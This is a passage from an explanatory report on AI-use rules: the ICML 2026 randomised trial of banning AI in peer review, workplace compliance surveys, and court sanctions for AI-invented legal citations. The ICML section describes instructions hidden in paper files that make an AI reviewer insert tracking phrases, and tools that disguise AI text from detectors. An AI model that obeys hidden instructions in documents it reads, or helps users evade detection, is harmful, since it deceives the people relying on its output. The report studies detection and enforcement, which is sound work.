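### Named staff and anonymous outsiders

The hospital's warning went to employees whom it knew by name and who could lose their jobs, whereas intruders who saw the banner could reasonably doubt that anybody would find them. If an intruder puts the chance of arrest at one in 100,000 and would lose $500,000 by going to prison, the expected penalty is $5. A banner that doubles the perceived chance raises the expected penalty only to $10, which is still less than most benefits of breaking in. A hospital employee who has just received questions from the Privacy Office may think that another breach is almost certain to be caught, in which case even a modest penalty is enough to deter them.

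Comparing the two cases cannot confirm this explanation, because they differ in other ways too. The hospital staff wanted to look at a record, usually one they had already viewed, and gained little from it, whereas the intruders had gone to some trouble to break in. The email was also personal and demanded a reply, while the banner was the same for every visitor. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. A cleaner test would be to send the hospital's kind of warning to named people who were trying to cause harm, or to threaten anonymous users with a penalty they had good reason to expect.

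The banner experiments also show that people who mean harm can sometimes be deterred. Decoys that appeared to have an administrator logged in had far fewer intrusions, and some intruders shortened their visits after seeing only a notice. But a legal warning on a login page is unlikely to keep out someone who has already decided to break in.

The insurer's claims handlers are more like the hospital's staff, if each logs in under their own name. If the company's software flagged a handler for pasting in a full medical file, the company could email them the same evening, name the file and ask for an explanation. Unlike an account ban, this would let the handler keep working. But most of the cost is in monitoring, since the company has to find the breach before it can send the email, and someone has to read the replies. The handler who writes threats to a former partner might stop after such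 an email or continue on a private phone, but may already have sent the first threat.

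## A ban on AI use tested at random: peer review at ICML 2026

The most direct test of an AI-use policy comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a conference for people who build the technology. ICML relies on peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before the organisers accept or reject them. In 2026 it received 24,661 papers, almost four times as many as in 2023, and had 17,886 reviewers. A chatbot can write a passable review quickly, which tempts busy reviewers and worries authors who want a person to judge their work.

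Reviewers who break a rule against AI use in peer review mostly do so knowingly, to save time or write better English. The results therefore show little about malicious users, but they measure how much a rule restrains people who would gain from breaking it.

### Two policies and a random choice between them

In 2025 ICML banned reviewers from using AI. Before the 2026 conference the organisers surveyed past reviewers about possible new rules and found them divided. Among the 74 who answered a question about a complete ban, about 40% strongly preferred it and about 30% strongly preferred permission to use AI, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025). The organisers decided to run two policies side by side, which ICML called conservative and permissive:

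- The conservative policy (the ban): reviewers could not use AI at any stage. The only exception was for inadvertent use in tools such as web search and grammar checkers.
- The permissive policy: reviewers could use AI to understand the paper and related research, and to polish their own writing. They could not ask it to assess the paper, identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review.

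Authors could insist on the ban for their own paper, and in 29.4% of cases they did. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and 49.9% said they would accept either. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues write in their March 2026 statement, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the ban. Nearly everyone under the ban had therefore asked for it or agreed to it. Some may have agreed reluctantly, because authors who insisted on the ban for their own paper had to be willing to review under it too.

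Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, used this arrangement for a randomised trial. Among reviewers who would accept either policy and whose papers all allowed the permissive one, they randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. The two groups should have been alike on average in workload, expertise and attitude to AI. But the sample does not represent reviewers in general, because it excludes the people keenest on AI and those most opposed to it.

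The rule was hard to miss, because each reviewer's policy appeared on their main page and again on every paper they had to review. Reviewers also had to tick a box on the review form, confirming that they had followed their policy and acknowledging that a breach could lead ICML to reject their own papers. Like the better oaths in the tax game, this attestation named a specific act, and reviewers made it when they handed in their work. Both groups had to tick the box, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

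### Three measures of compliance

Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each randomised group through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classified 51.8% of reviews under the ban as AI-generated or mixed, compared with 64.6% under the permissive policy. The share was therefore 12.8 percentage points lower under the ban, or about 20% lower in relative terms. If the reviews are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 7 to 19 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

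The ban reduced AI-involved reviews by roughly a fifth compared with the permissive policy. In relative terms, that is about the same as the effect of the average honesty oath in the tax game.

The organisers also had a way of detecting AI use by individual reviewers. They hid an instruction in each paper's file that an AI system would see but a person would not. The instruction was to include two phrases in the answer, drawn at random for each paper from a list of about 170,000. Software then searched each paper's reviews for its two phrases and found them in about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban and about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 under the permissive policy.

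In July 2026, Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously. Of those under the ban, 22.5% admitted using AI, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive policy.

| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy | Relative difference | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews in which the classifier found AI involvement | 51.8% | 64.6% | 20% | Yes |
| Reviews containing the hidden phrases | about 1.5% | about 2.9% | about 48% | No |
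| Reviewers who admitted using AI | 22.5% | 91.5% | 75% | No |

Depending on the measure, the ban seems to have cut AI use by a fifth, a half or three-quarters.

### Why the measures disagree

Only the classifier figures come from the randomised groups. The other two measures compare all reviewers under the ban with all reviewers under the permissive policy, and many of them had chosen their policy. Reviewers who ask for a ban on AI probably use it less to begin with.

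Across the wider conference, the classifier Pangram labelled 59.0% of reviews as human-written among reviewers who had asked for the ban, and 29.0% among those who had asked for the permissive policy and got it. That 30-point gap is more than twice the gap between the randomised groups. An organisation that compared departments that had adopted an AI ban with those that had not could overestimate the ban's effect just as badly.

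The measures also catch different behaviour. The hidden phrases mainly reveal reviewers who gave the paper to an AI system and copied its answer into the review. Agarwal and colleagues say these may be only some of the most careless cases. Reviewers under the ban also had more to lose if caught, and the method was public for almost the whole review period, so some of them may have taken more care to hide their AI use.

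The classifier can detect AI wording in the finished text, whether or not the reviewer gave the system the paper, but it misses a reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a theorem and then wrote the whole review unaided. Reviewers commonly use AI for this kind of help. Among those who told Kim and colleagues that they had used AI, 66.5% had used it to understand the paper and 37.5% to look into related work, while 73.8% had used it to edit or polish their own text.

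The survey can capture all of these uses, but only if respondents remember and admit them. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of respondents admitted using AI, while the classifier found AI involvement in 64.6% of reviews, which makes sense if much of the use left no trace in the text. Under the ban, only 22.5% admitted using AI, but the classifier found it in 51.8% of reviews. The most likely reason is that many reviewers who broke the ban did not admit it or did not answer the survey. Some online workers in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment also seem to have hidden their AI use.

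Kim and colleagues also excluded from the survey the 506 reviewers whom the organisers had caught breaking the ban, roughly 4.5% of those under it. Including them would raise the share who used AI from 22.5% to about 26%, if the people who answered were typical of the rest.

The respondents probably were not typical. Only 1,311 reviewers responded, about 7% of the total. ICML gives gold awards to the best quarter of reviewers, but gold award holders made up 41% of those who answered the question about awards. Kim and colleagues corrected for this imbalance and got 23.3% instead of 22.5%, but such a correction can't account for reviewers who didn't respond because they had broken the rule. Another 124 respondents said they were unsure which policy they had followed. Some may have forgotten after two months, or preferred not to say.

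### How far to trust the classifier

The main result depends on AI-detection software, which makes mistakes. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested Pangram and four other detectors on 50,156 peer reviews. They took 3,499 reviews that people had written by 2017, before chatbots could have helped, and used AI systems to produce other versions. AI wrote some versions entirely and only polished the human text in others.

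Pangram made no errors on the fully human reviews and identified 98.3% of the fully AI-written ones. It did much worse on the polished reviews, labelling 74.7% human-written, 3.1% AI-generated and the rest mixed. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) audited Pangram and three other detectors, and Chicago Booth reports that only Pangram met the researchers' standard on text from all four AI models they used. Jabarian and Imas warn that such results can go out of date as detectors, AI systems and tools for disguising AI text change.

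If these error rates hold for ICML, Pangram rarely mistook unaided writing for AI text, so most of the 51.8% did involve AI. It would have missed about three-quarters of the reviews that AI had only polished. The permissive policy allowed polishing, so more of these missed reviews were probably in the permissive group, and the ban may have reduced AI use by more than 12.8 points.

The same figures suggest that much of the forbidden use went beyond light polishing. If every reviewer under the ban had used AI only to polish a review, Pangram would have found AI involvement in about 25% of reviews, less than half the share it did find. In practice, polishing is hard to separate from writing. Saha and colleagues found that an AI system asked to polish a review sometimes added new criticisms, especially if it also had the paper or hadn't been told to keep to the original content. A reviewer who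 meant only to fix some grammar could have submitted criticisms that the AI had added.

These rates may not hold for ICML. Pangram's developers may have trained it on the old human reviews, which would inflate its perfect score on them. Kim and colleagues also ran their analysis months after Saha and colleagues did, on text from newer AI systems. And the ban permitted grammar checkers, which can change how Pangram labels a human review. When Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion from a commercial grammar checker on 100 human reviews, Pangram labelled 11 of them mixed. Some reviewers who obeyed the ban may therefore count as AI-involved, but at that rate they could account for only a small part of the 51.8%.

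Reviewers under the ban also had more reason to disguise AI text, and doing so successfully would make the ban look more effective than it was. But after a commercial disguising tool had rewritten a set of AI-written reviews, Pangram still labelled 92.8% of them AI-generated or mixed. A more determined reviewer might evade detection more often, though simple disguise is unlikely to account for a fall of a fifth.

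Errors matter much more when an organisation uses a classifier to punish individuals. If all the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy had been AI-polished human drafts, which the policy allowed, a 3.1% error rate would have led to about 1,050 false accusations of having AI write the review. Saha and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently enforce a rule that allows AI polishing but forbids AI writing. A complete ban is easier to police in one respect, because polished reviews also break the rule, but most of them would escape detection. Chicago Booth describes a proposal that institutions first decide what share of human writing they are willing to flag by mistake, such as 0.5%, and then compare detectors at that level.

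### Two policies compared, with no group left free

Every reviewer in the trial had to follow one of the two policies, so the 20% fall is the effect of a ban compared with limited permission. Compared with no policy at all, the effect could be larger or smaller. Reviewers with no rule might have used AI more freely than those under the permissive policy, which would make the effect larger. But being told that polishing was acceptable may have encouraged some reviewers who would otherwise have hesitated. If the permissive group therefore used more AI than an unregulated group would have, the effect would be smaller.

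The 64.6% under the permissive policy is also not a rate of misuse, because much of it could be polishing that the rules allowed. Only the ban makes nearly all AI text in a review a breach, except for changes made by a grammar checker.

Both policies forbade reviewers to let AI judge the paper, which was what the organisers most wanted to prevent. The trial does not show whether either rule made this less common, because the classifier cannot identify whose opinion a sentence expresses. The hidden-phrase results are more direct evidence, since they mostly identify reviews that an AI system wrote after reading the paper, and these were about half as common under the ban. But reviewers were not randomly assigned to the groups in that comparison, and some of the difference must come from the kind of person who chooses a ban.

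The insurer with 500 claims handlers faces a similar choice. It could give the unfiltered system to only a few staff, or give it to everyone with a list of forbidden uses. The ICML trial compared two written rules of roughly these kinds, but neither rule changed what reviewers could open on their own computers. If the insurer withheld the login, it would be using a technical control, and the trial doesn't show how well that would work.

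### Why reviewers broke the rules and why others kept them

Of the survey respondents under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted using AI in at least one way that the policy explicitly forbade. About 24% had asked AI to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 15% to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Another large group had used AI in ways that the policy did not clearly address. About 41%, for instance, had used it to check whether the paper was technically correct, and 23% to turn their notes into full text.

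A larger share of reviewers therefore admitted breaking the lenient rule than the strict one. This does not show that the ban worked better, because people who prefer to work with AI were concentrated under the permissive policy, and the two rules forbade different things. Still, a limited permission is easy to overstep. A reviewer who has the paper open in a chatbot to ask what a theorem means, which is allowed, can go on to ask for a list of the paper's weaknesses without any warning from the software that this breaks the rule, while a reviewer under a ban would have to open a forbidden tool first.

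Kim and colleagues asked reviewers who had used AI whether any of their use might have been inappropriate, and 527 replied. Those who acknowledged questionable use commonly blamed too many papers, too little time and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. One respondent said an AI system had sometimes influenced their final judgement of a paper. Kim and colleagues do not report how many people gave each reason, and the question covered other conferences as well as ICML, so the answers cannot show how much of the misuse a lighter workload would have prevented.

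The two excuses call for different remedies. Uncertainty about the rule leads to careless misuse, which better examples might reduce. ICML did publish examples, including a complete sample workflow, which suggests that some reviewers never read them or faced cases they did not cover. Examples cannot fix the knowing misuse that comes from work pressure. Respondents recommended giving each reviewer fewer papers and matching papers more closely to reviewers' expertise, which would reduce the benefit of cheating without changing the rule.

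Of the 609 non-users who explained why they had avoided AI, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy. Smaller groups wanted to preserve their independent judgement (22.2%), distrusted AI's ability to review (21.5%) or had no need for it (12.2%), and many gave more than one reason. Some may have cited compliance because it is a respectable answer to give to a conference, and some would have avoided AI anyway, so the survey does not show that the ban alone held back six in ten. But the randomised result confirms that it held back some of them. Based on the classifier figures, the ban kept AI text out of about one in five reviews that would otherwise have contained it.

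### Enforcement

On 18 March 2026, the organisers announced that the hidden-phrase check had flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the process because the check had flagged more than half of their reviews.

The heaviest penalty fell on reviewers who had submitted their own papers to the conference. According to ICML, each submission had to nominate a qualified author to review other people's papers, which is called reciprocal reviewing. ICML warned in its *Peer-review Ethics* that reviewers who broke the AI policy could have all their own submissions rejected, whatever the merit of the work. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. Co-authors who had followed every rule lost their papers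 too. The other 108 reviewers had no such paper and lost only their reviews or their place as reviewers.

To reduce the risk of false accusations, the organisers did not use a general AI detector for enforcement, and a person checked every flagged review in case the reviewer had only noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at about 1 in 10,000. They stress that a flag is not a judgement of the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions.

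Such a strict test misses most breaches. If AI was used in 22.5% of the reviews under the ban, the same as the share of reviewers who admitted using it, the check found about one in 15 of those reviews. If the share was closer to the classifier's 51.8%, the check found about one in 35.

At that detection rate, even a severe penalty may not deter much. Suppose a reviewer values an accepted paper at 200 hours of work. ICML accepts about a quarter of submissions, so a reviewer whose paper is rejected early loses about 50 hours on average. If the reviewer expects the organisers to catch one breach in 30, the expected penalty for using AI on one review is less than two hours, and a chatbot could easily save that much. Embarrassment and the anger of co-authors would add to the penalty, but reviewers who think they are too careful to be caught will expect a smaller one.

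The trial does not show how reviewers behave after seeing colleagues punished. From the start, ICML had threatened to reject papers, but it issued the 497 rejections only after reviewers had written their reviews. Anyone reviewing for ICML now knows that the organisers will carry out the threat, which may have made punishment seem more likely. Some people may also have learned to hide their AI use better. Saha and colleagues predict this second response, arguing that detection under a ban mostly catches careless violators and pushes determined ones to get better at evading it.

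### Does an unenforceable rule punish only the honest?

Many survey respondents doubted that a conference could enforce any AI policy. Some concluded that it should drop the restrictions, which "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Of the reviewers who used AI, 76.3% said that it saved them time and 76.2% that it improved their reviews. A ban takes these benefits only from the reviewers who obey it, and those who don't will probably escape detection.

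People who take this view want conferences to judge the review rather than how it was written, and to penalise anyone who submits a poor or careless one. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, had a policy of this kind in 2026. Reviewers who used AI had to disclose it and were responsible for whatever it produced. This gives reviewers less reason to hide their AI use, since they can admit it and still benefit from it. But the organisers must then be able to recognise a bad review, and one that AI has written fluently may look good. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers at ICML, gave slightly higher quality ratings to the reviews of papers under the permissive policy. Those reviews were also about 7% longer, which may partly explain the ratings.

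Other respondents drew the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. They argued that if nobody can police the boundary between polishing a review and writing it, any permission will gradually expand, so a complete ban is the only defensible rule even if some people break it. The 36.5% who admitted a forbidden use under the permissive policy lend this argument some support, as do Saha and colleagues' results on polished text. Of the 723 respondents who wrote about the difficulty of enforcement, only 29 said that imperfect compliance would change the policy they preferred, while 315 said it would not and the rest did not say.

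ICML's organisers did not expect full compliance. In December 2025, Agarwal and colleagues predicted that breaches would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", and said they could not realistically enforce parts of the permissive policy, such as the requirement to use AI services that protect authors' privacy. They compared these parts to the confidentiality of peer review, for which conferences have always relied on reviewers' honesty. After the rejections, they defended strong action against violators as a way to protect trust within the field. The written rule also made the punishment fair, because reviewers had agreed to it in advance.

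The ban reduced AI involvement by about a fifth among reviewers who had no strong preference, and the check caught 506 violators. This shows that the strongest version of the complaint, that such a rule does nothing, is wrong. The complaint is still correct about who bears most of the burden. ICML eased that burden by exempting the reviewers who most wanted to use AI, and many employers could do the same when only some of the work is sensitive.

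Whether a reduction of a fifth justifies the ban depends on how much harm each breach does. The result was disappointing for authors who had insisted on the ban, since the classifier labelled only 50.6% of the reviews of their papers as human-written. However, the policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it had randomly moved to the ban and 26.5% of those that stayed under the permissive policy.

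When reviewers from the two randomised groups judged the same papers, their average scores differed by 0.002 on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.07. This does not show that AI use was harmless, because the two policies produced only modestly different amounts of it. If the ban's only effect was to remove AI from about 13% of reviews, AI could have shifted the score in each of those reviews by as much as half a point without the trial detecting it, and a shift of that size from one reviewer could matter for a paper near the borderline.

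Kim and colleagues, several of whom helped to organise the conference and enforce its rules, favour clearer guidance, better incentives and more open disclosure over strict rules that nobody can enforce. Some respondents wanted the conference to supply its own AI tool, which would restrict reviewers to approved tasks and record what they asked. This would partly replace trust with a technical control, although Kim and colleagues point out that reviewers could still use other tools. Unlike ICML, the insurer can already log the system its handlers work in, so it could see a forbidden request there instead of inferring one from the finished letter.

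## AI rules at work: staff surveys and invented citations in court

ICML could compare two randomly chosen groups of reviewers, but employers with an AI policy can seldom make a comparison like that. Much of the evidence about workplace rules therefore comes from surveys in which staff describe their own behaviour. Courts provide a second kind of evidence, because when a lawyer's brief relies on a case that an AI system made up, the other side often notices, and the judge's response goes on the public record.

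### What employees admit

University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The workplace results come from the employed respondents, who numbered more than 32,000 according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

The survey asked employees how often they had done certain things at work, including using AI "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". They could answer never, rarely, sometimes, often or very often. The headline figures count everyone who did not answer "never", so someone who broke the rules once counts the same as someone who breaks them every day.

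- Almost half of the employees who use AI said they had done so in ways that broke their employer's rules.
- 48% had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public AI tool. About 34% had done this at least sometimes.
- 57% had concealed their AI use, for instance by presenting AI-generated content as their own.
- 56% had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.
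- 66% had relied on an AI system's output without evaluating it.

Some of this misuse is careless and some is knowing, but the survey answers do not distinguish between the two. A person who uses a tool without knowing whether their employer allows it may never have thought about it, or may prefer not to ask. Work pressure seems to contribute, as it did at ICML. Employees who felt more strain at work also reported more careless use of AI, with a correlation of 0.31.

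About 47% of surveyed employees reported some training or education in AI. This included university courses and training at work or elsewhere, so a machine learning degree and an hour on the employer's AI rules counted equally. In the survey's statistical model, AI literacy was the strongest predictor of both how much people used AI and how critically they used it. Trained employees may therefore check a larger share of AI output but also produce far more of it, and the survey does not show which effect is larger.

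### Why a ban can look worse than no policy

The researchers asked people whether their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and compared the answers with how many had uploaded sensitive company information or copyrighted material to a public AI tool.

| Employer's policy, according to the employee | Share of employees | Had uploaded such material |
|---|---|---|
| Bans generative AI | 6% | 67% |
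| Guides its use | 34% | 56% |
| No policy | 41% | 33% |
| Don't know | 19% | 38% |

On these figures, staff under a ban were twice as likely to upload sensitive material as staff with no policy. The researchers suggest that bans may be ineffective and that employers need clear guidance and education. The table shows that many people break the rules, but it cannot show that bans fail to reduce uploads, let alone that they increase them.

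One reason is that the percentages appear to describe employees who use AI, not all employees. Suppose two companies have 1,000 staff each. At the first, which bans AI, 200 people use it anyway, and 67% of them (134 people) upload something sensitive. At the second, which has no policy, 600 people use AI, and 33% of them (198 people) upload something sensitive. With the ban, 64 fewer people upload sensitive material, but the company looks worse in the table because only the people most willing to break rules still use AI there.

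The correlation may also arise because leaks, or the risk of them, prompt companies to write policies. Banks, for example, have many confidential files to protect, and some companies write a policy only after a leak. Differences between countries could contribute too. In emerging economies, 72% of employees use AI at least every few months, compared with 49% in advanced economies. Employers in emerging economies are also more likely to have rules for AI use. If uploads are more common there as well, policies and uploads would be correlated worldwide even if policies had no effect.

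Finally, a policy may change what people report. An employee who has learned that a customer list is sensitive will remember uploading one, while someone at a company with no rules may not think of it as sensitive. The survey was anonymous, but the researchers expect that some people played down their misuse. A better study would survey the same staff before and after their employer introduced a policy, and compare them with staff at similar companies that did not yet have one.

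### Staff who do not know the rules

Two smaller studies looked at what employees know. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work, apparently in early 2024. Of these, 103 said their employer had a policy on such tools. Everyone then judged 11 statements about how ChatGPT stores and processes data, and "unsure" counted as wrong.

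People with a policy got 39% of the 11 statements right and people without one got 34%, a gap of about half a statement. Both groups scored below the 50% expected from random true-or-false guessing, although they could also answer "unsure". Nine in ten participants wrongly thought that ChatGPT's privacy policy guaranteed to anonymise their personal information, a dangerous belief for anyone pasting in a client's file.

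Nirschl and colleagues conclude that policies improve knowledge, but they acknowledge that organisations with policies may already have been more alert to privacy. The group without a policy also included people whose employer had one they had not heard of, so the study partly compared staff who notice policies with staff who do not. It measured knowledge, not behaviour, and only 12 people said their employer required training or an awareness measure before they could use the tool.

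*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) reports interviews at a software company between July and September 2026. Of the 65 people who answered a question about AI policy, 41 knew of none, 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details, and six said they knew the policy and followed it. Frequent users were only slightly better informed, with 31 of 36 unaware of any policy or unclear about its details.

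Employees could choose only from those three answers, so none could say they knew the policy and broke it. The interviewer also worked for the company. Verì notes that the answers do not establish whether the company had a policy. If it did, the policy never reached most of these employees, so it failed at the first of Cranor's steps for them.

### A signature on every brief

Lawyers should be a much easier case. AI systems sometimes hallucinate, or present invented information as fact, and in legal work they may cite court decisions that do not exist. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recounts how a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts have since issued standing orders on AI, and the profession has produced formal ethics opinions and training courses. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's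 Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observes that the problem persists despite all of these.

American lawyers also make an attestation each time they file. Under a procedural rule called Rule 11, signing a brief certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law supports the legal arguments. The attestation is specific and the lawyer makes it when handing in the work, features that seemed to help in the tax game. It also carries real penalties, and an opponent has every reason to check it.

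The penalties can be large. A federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Smaller fines are also common. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 for using AI to draft most or all of a brief and filing it unchecked, and found that the lawyer had not been forthcoming when questioned. Another judge imposed a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, writing that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

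A lawyer who believes an invented citation is genuine sees no risk in filing it, however large the fine. The threat of a fine can deter such filings only by making lawyers check even the citations that look sound.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used count of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that no court mentioned in a decision.

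The total grew from 206 in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) to 712 around the end of that year (Stanford CIS, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

The running total can only rise, but new cases have become less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. The 2026 figures and the 712 earlier cases add up to 2,102, so about 230 of the current total are probably older decisions that Charlotin found later. The latest quarters may grow in the same way, which would reduce the decline. In Britain, by contrast, the count in a tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, which includes suspected cases, rose from 76 in early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False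 Citations*) to 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

The growth since 2023 in false citations found by courts doesn't necessarily mean that warnings and training have failed, because lawyers now use AI far more, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, had used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If courts found false citations in 200 of 100,000 AI-assisted filings one year and in 400 of 300,000 the next, the count would double but the rate would fall by a third, from 0.2% to about 0.13%.

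The same reasoning makes the recent decline more impressive, because the number of cases fell while use was probably still rising. But training may not be the reason. According to Robert, Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and describes hallucinations as mainly a technical issue. Lawyers were also taking courses and reading about fines in the same months, so it's impossible to tell from the count how much each of these contributed.

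To find the rate, researchers would need to know how many filings were prepared with AI and check the citations in a random sample of them, so that the result didn't depend on which errors judges happened to notice. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that Stanford researchers have begun on the first part by looking for AI-assisted text in 127,518 civil complaints from four county courts in California and Oklahoma. To judge whether policies work, researchers would then have to compare lawyers at firms with and without AI training.

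That comparison matters because, as Hicks notes, most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. They have no firm, no AI policy and usually no legal training, so their mistakes don't show that a law firm's course has failed. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

### Three failures under an AI policy

Individual cases cannot supply a rate either, because nobody hears about the briefs that a policy saved. They can show where a policy failed.

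The clearest example comes from Delaware, where a partner at the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief in a dispute over legal fees in January 2026. Five days later the opposing lawyers told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The judge described the partner's response in a July 2026 order, Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. The partner admitted that an AI tool had revised the text and that nobody had verified the result, and attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. The partner also filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements. It still cited one real decision for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries that the decision does not contain.

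This firm had done most of what an employer could do with policies and training. Its July 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to check all AI output, and over 200 staff had taken its AI ethics course by the time the partner filed the brief, according to Brinsa's summary of the final ruling. The partner chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, led internal training and was running the pilot of the AI tool. A junior lawyer and a paralegal were supposed to check the citations, and the partner filed the brief without personally verifying them.

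The rule had certainly reached this partner, who must also have read and understood it. It failed at one of Cranor's last two steps, either because the partner did not recognise that this brief needed a personal check or because delegating the check was easier. The first would be careless misuse and the second closer to knowing misuse. Forgetfulness is much harder to accept as an explanation for the correction, because the opposing side had already pointed out the errors. Will wrote that lawyers cannot delegate this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

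Software that looks up whether a case exists would have caught little here, since the cited cases were real. A program that compared each quotation with the original decision could have flagged the false quotations, but someone would still have had to read the cases to see that the argument's descriptions of them were wrong. Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records.

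In a patent case, a ban on AI failed for a different reason. One lawyer used ChatGPT to find case law for a brief, intended to check the results but did not, and blamed emotional strain. Co-counsel at another firm, Buether Joe, said they had not known and pointed to their firm's strict ban on AI in court filings, according to Supreme Today AI's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11 Sanctions for Generative AI Misuse*. The details match Lexos Media v. Overstock, a Kansas case in which, according to Will, the court sanctioned lawyers over AI-generated citations. Buether Joe's ban covered only its own staff, so it did not apply to the lawyer who used ChatGPT. It may also have led the firm's lawyers to assume that the brief contained no AI text.

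The third example comes from the US Justice Department. One of its lawyers breached department policy by uploading confidential documents to a public AI platform. They included two documents under a court's protective order and records with employees' medical information, according to Brinsa's account of the department's own summary. As in the hospital trial, monitoring revealed the breach, when the department detected the upload of the first of these documents. The policy evidently did not prevent the upload, but Brinsa's account does not say whether the lawyer knew the policy, so it is unclear which step failed.

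In a separate matter, a federal prosecutor whose filing contained fabricated quotations told the court that it was a draft filed by mistake, and did not mention AI. The department's investigators found that the prosecutor had knowingly violated the duty of candour. The original error may have been careless, but a course on how AI systems hallucinate would not have prevented the deliberately misleading explanation.

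### Training as legal protection

In November 2026 the Delaware court ordered the partner to pay $2,500 personally. Under Rule 11 a law firm normally shares responsibility for what its partners file, but the court treated this firm's policy and training as exceptional circumstances and did not hold it responsible, according to Brinsa. The court also decided that the partner did not need to take a course on AI ethics, having already completed several and taught the subject.

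The ruling is fair to a firm that had made an effort, but it gives other firms a reason to run AI courses whether or not the courses prevent errors. US harassment law created the same incentive in 1998. A firm that wants protection in court needs a written policy and a record of who attended the courses, which cost far less than checking every citation before filing.

European law has also pushed employers towards training. From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough AI literacy. It did not prescribe a course or exam. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one requiring the Commission and national governments to encourage companies to take such measures. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, so the 2025 wording of the article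 may no longer be current. Under either approach, a company could train all its staff without checking whether they then used AI more carefully.

An employer could test whether AI training works by using the method of the phishing trials. A law firm could randomly choose which half of its staff takes the AI course first. A few months later, it could add an AI-drafted memo with one invented case to everyone's ordinary work and record who catches the mistake before the memo leaves the firm. If each group had 100 people and half of the untrained staff caught the error, the course would have to raise that share by about 20 percentage points for the firm to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Several firms would have to pool their results to detect a smaller effect.

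## Usage policies for the general public: banned accounts and broken terms

Someone who uses a chatbot at home has no employer to train them or check their work. The main user-side safeguard for the general public is the AI company's acceptable-use policy, which OpenAI and Anthropic call a usage policy. These policies cover far more people than any hospital course or conference rule, and both companies publish some of their findings on violations.

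### What the policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on 20 November, forbid using its systems for weapons development, malicious hacking, fraud, harassment and election interference. They also forbid some uses that are legal in many places, such as real-money gambling and political campaigning. Customers may not automate decisions that seriously affect people in areas such as housing, medicine and insurance unless a person reviews them.

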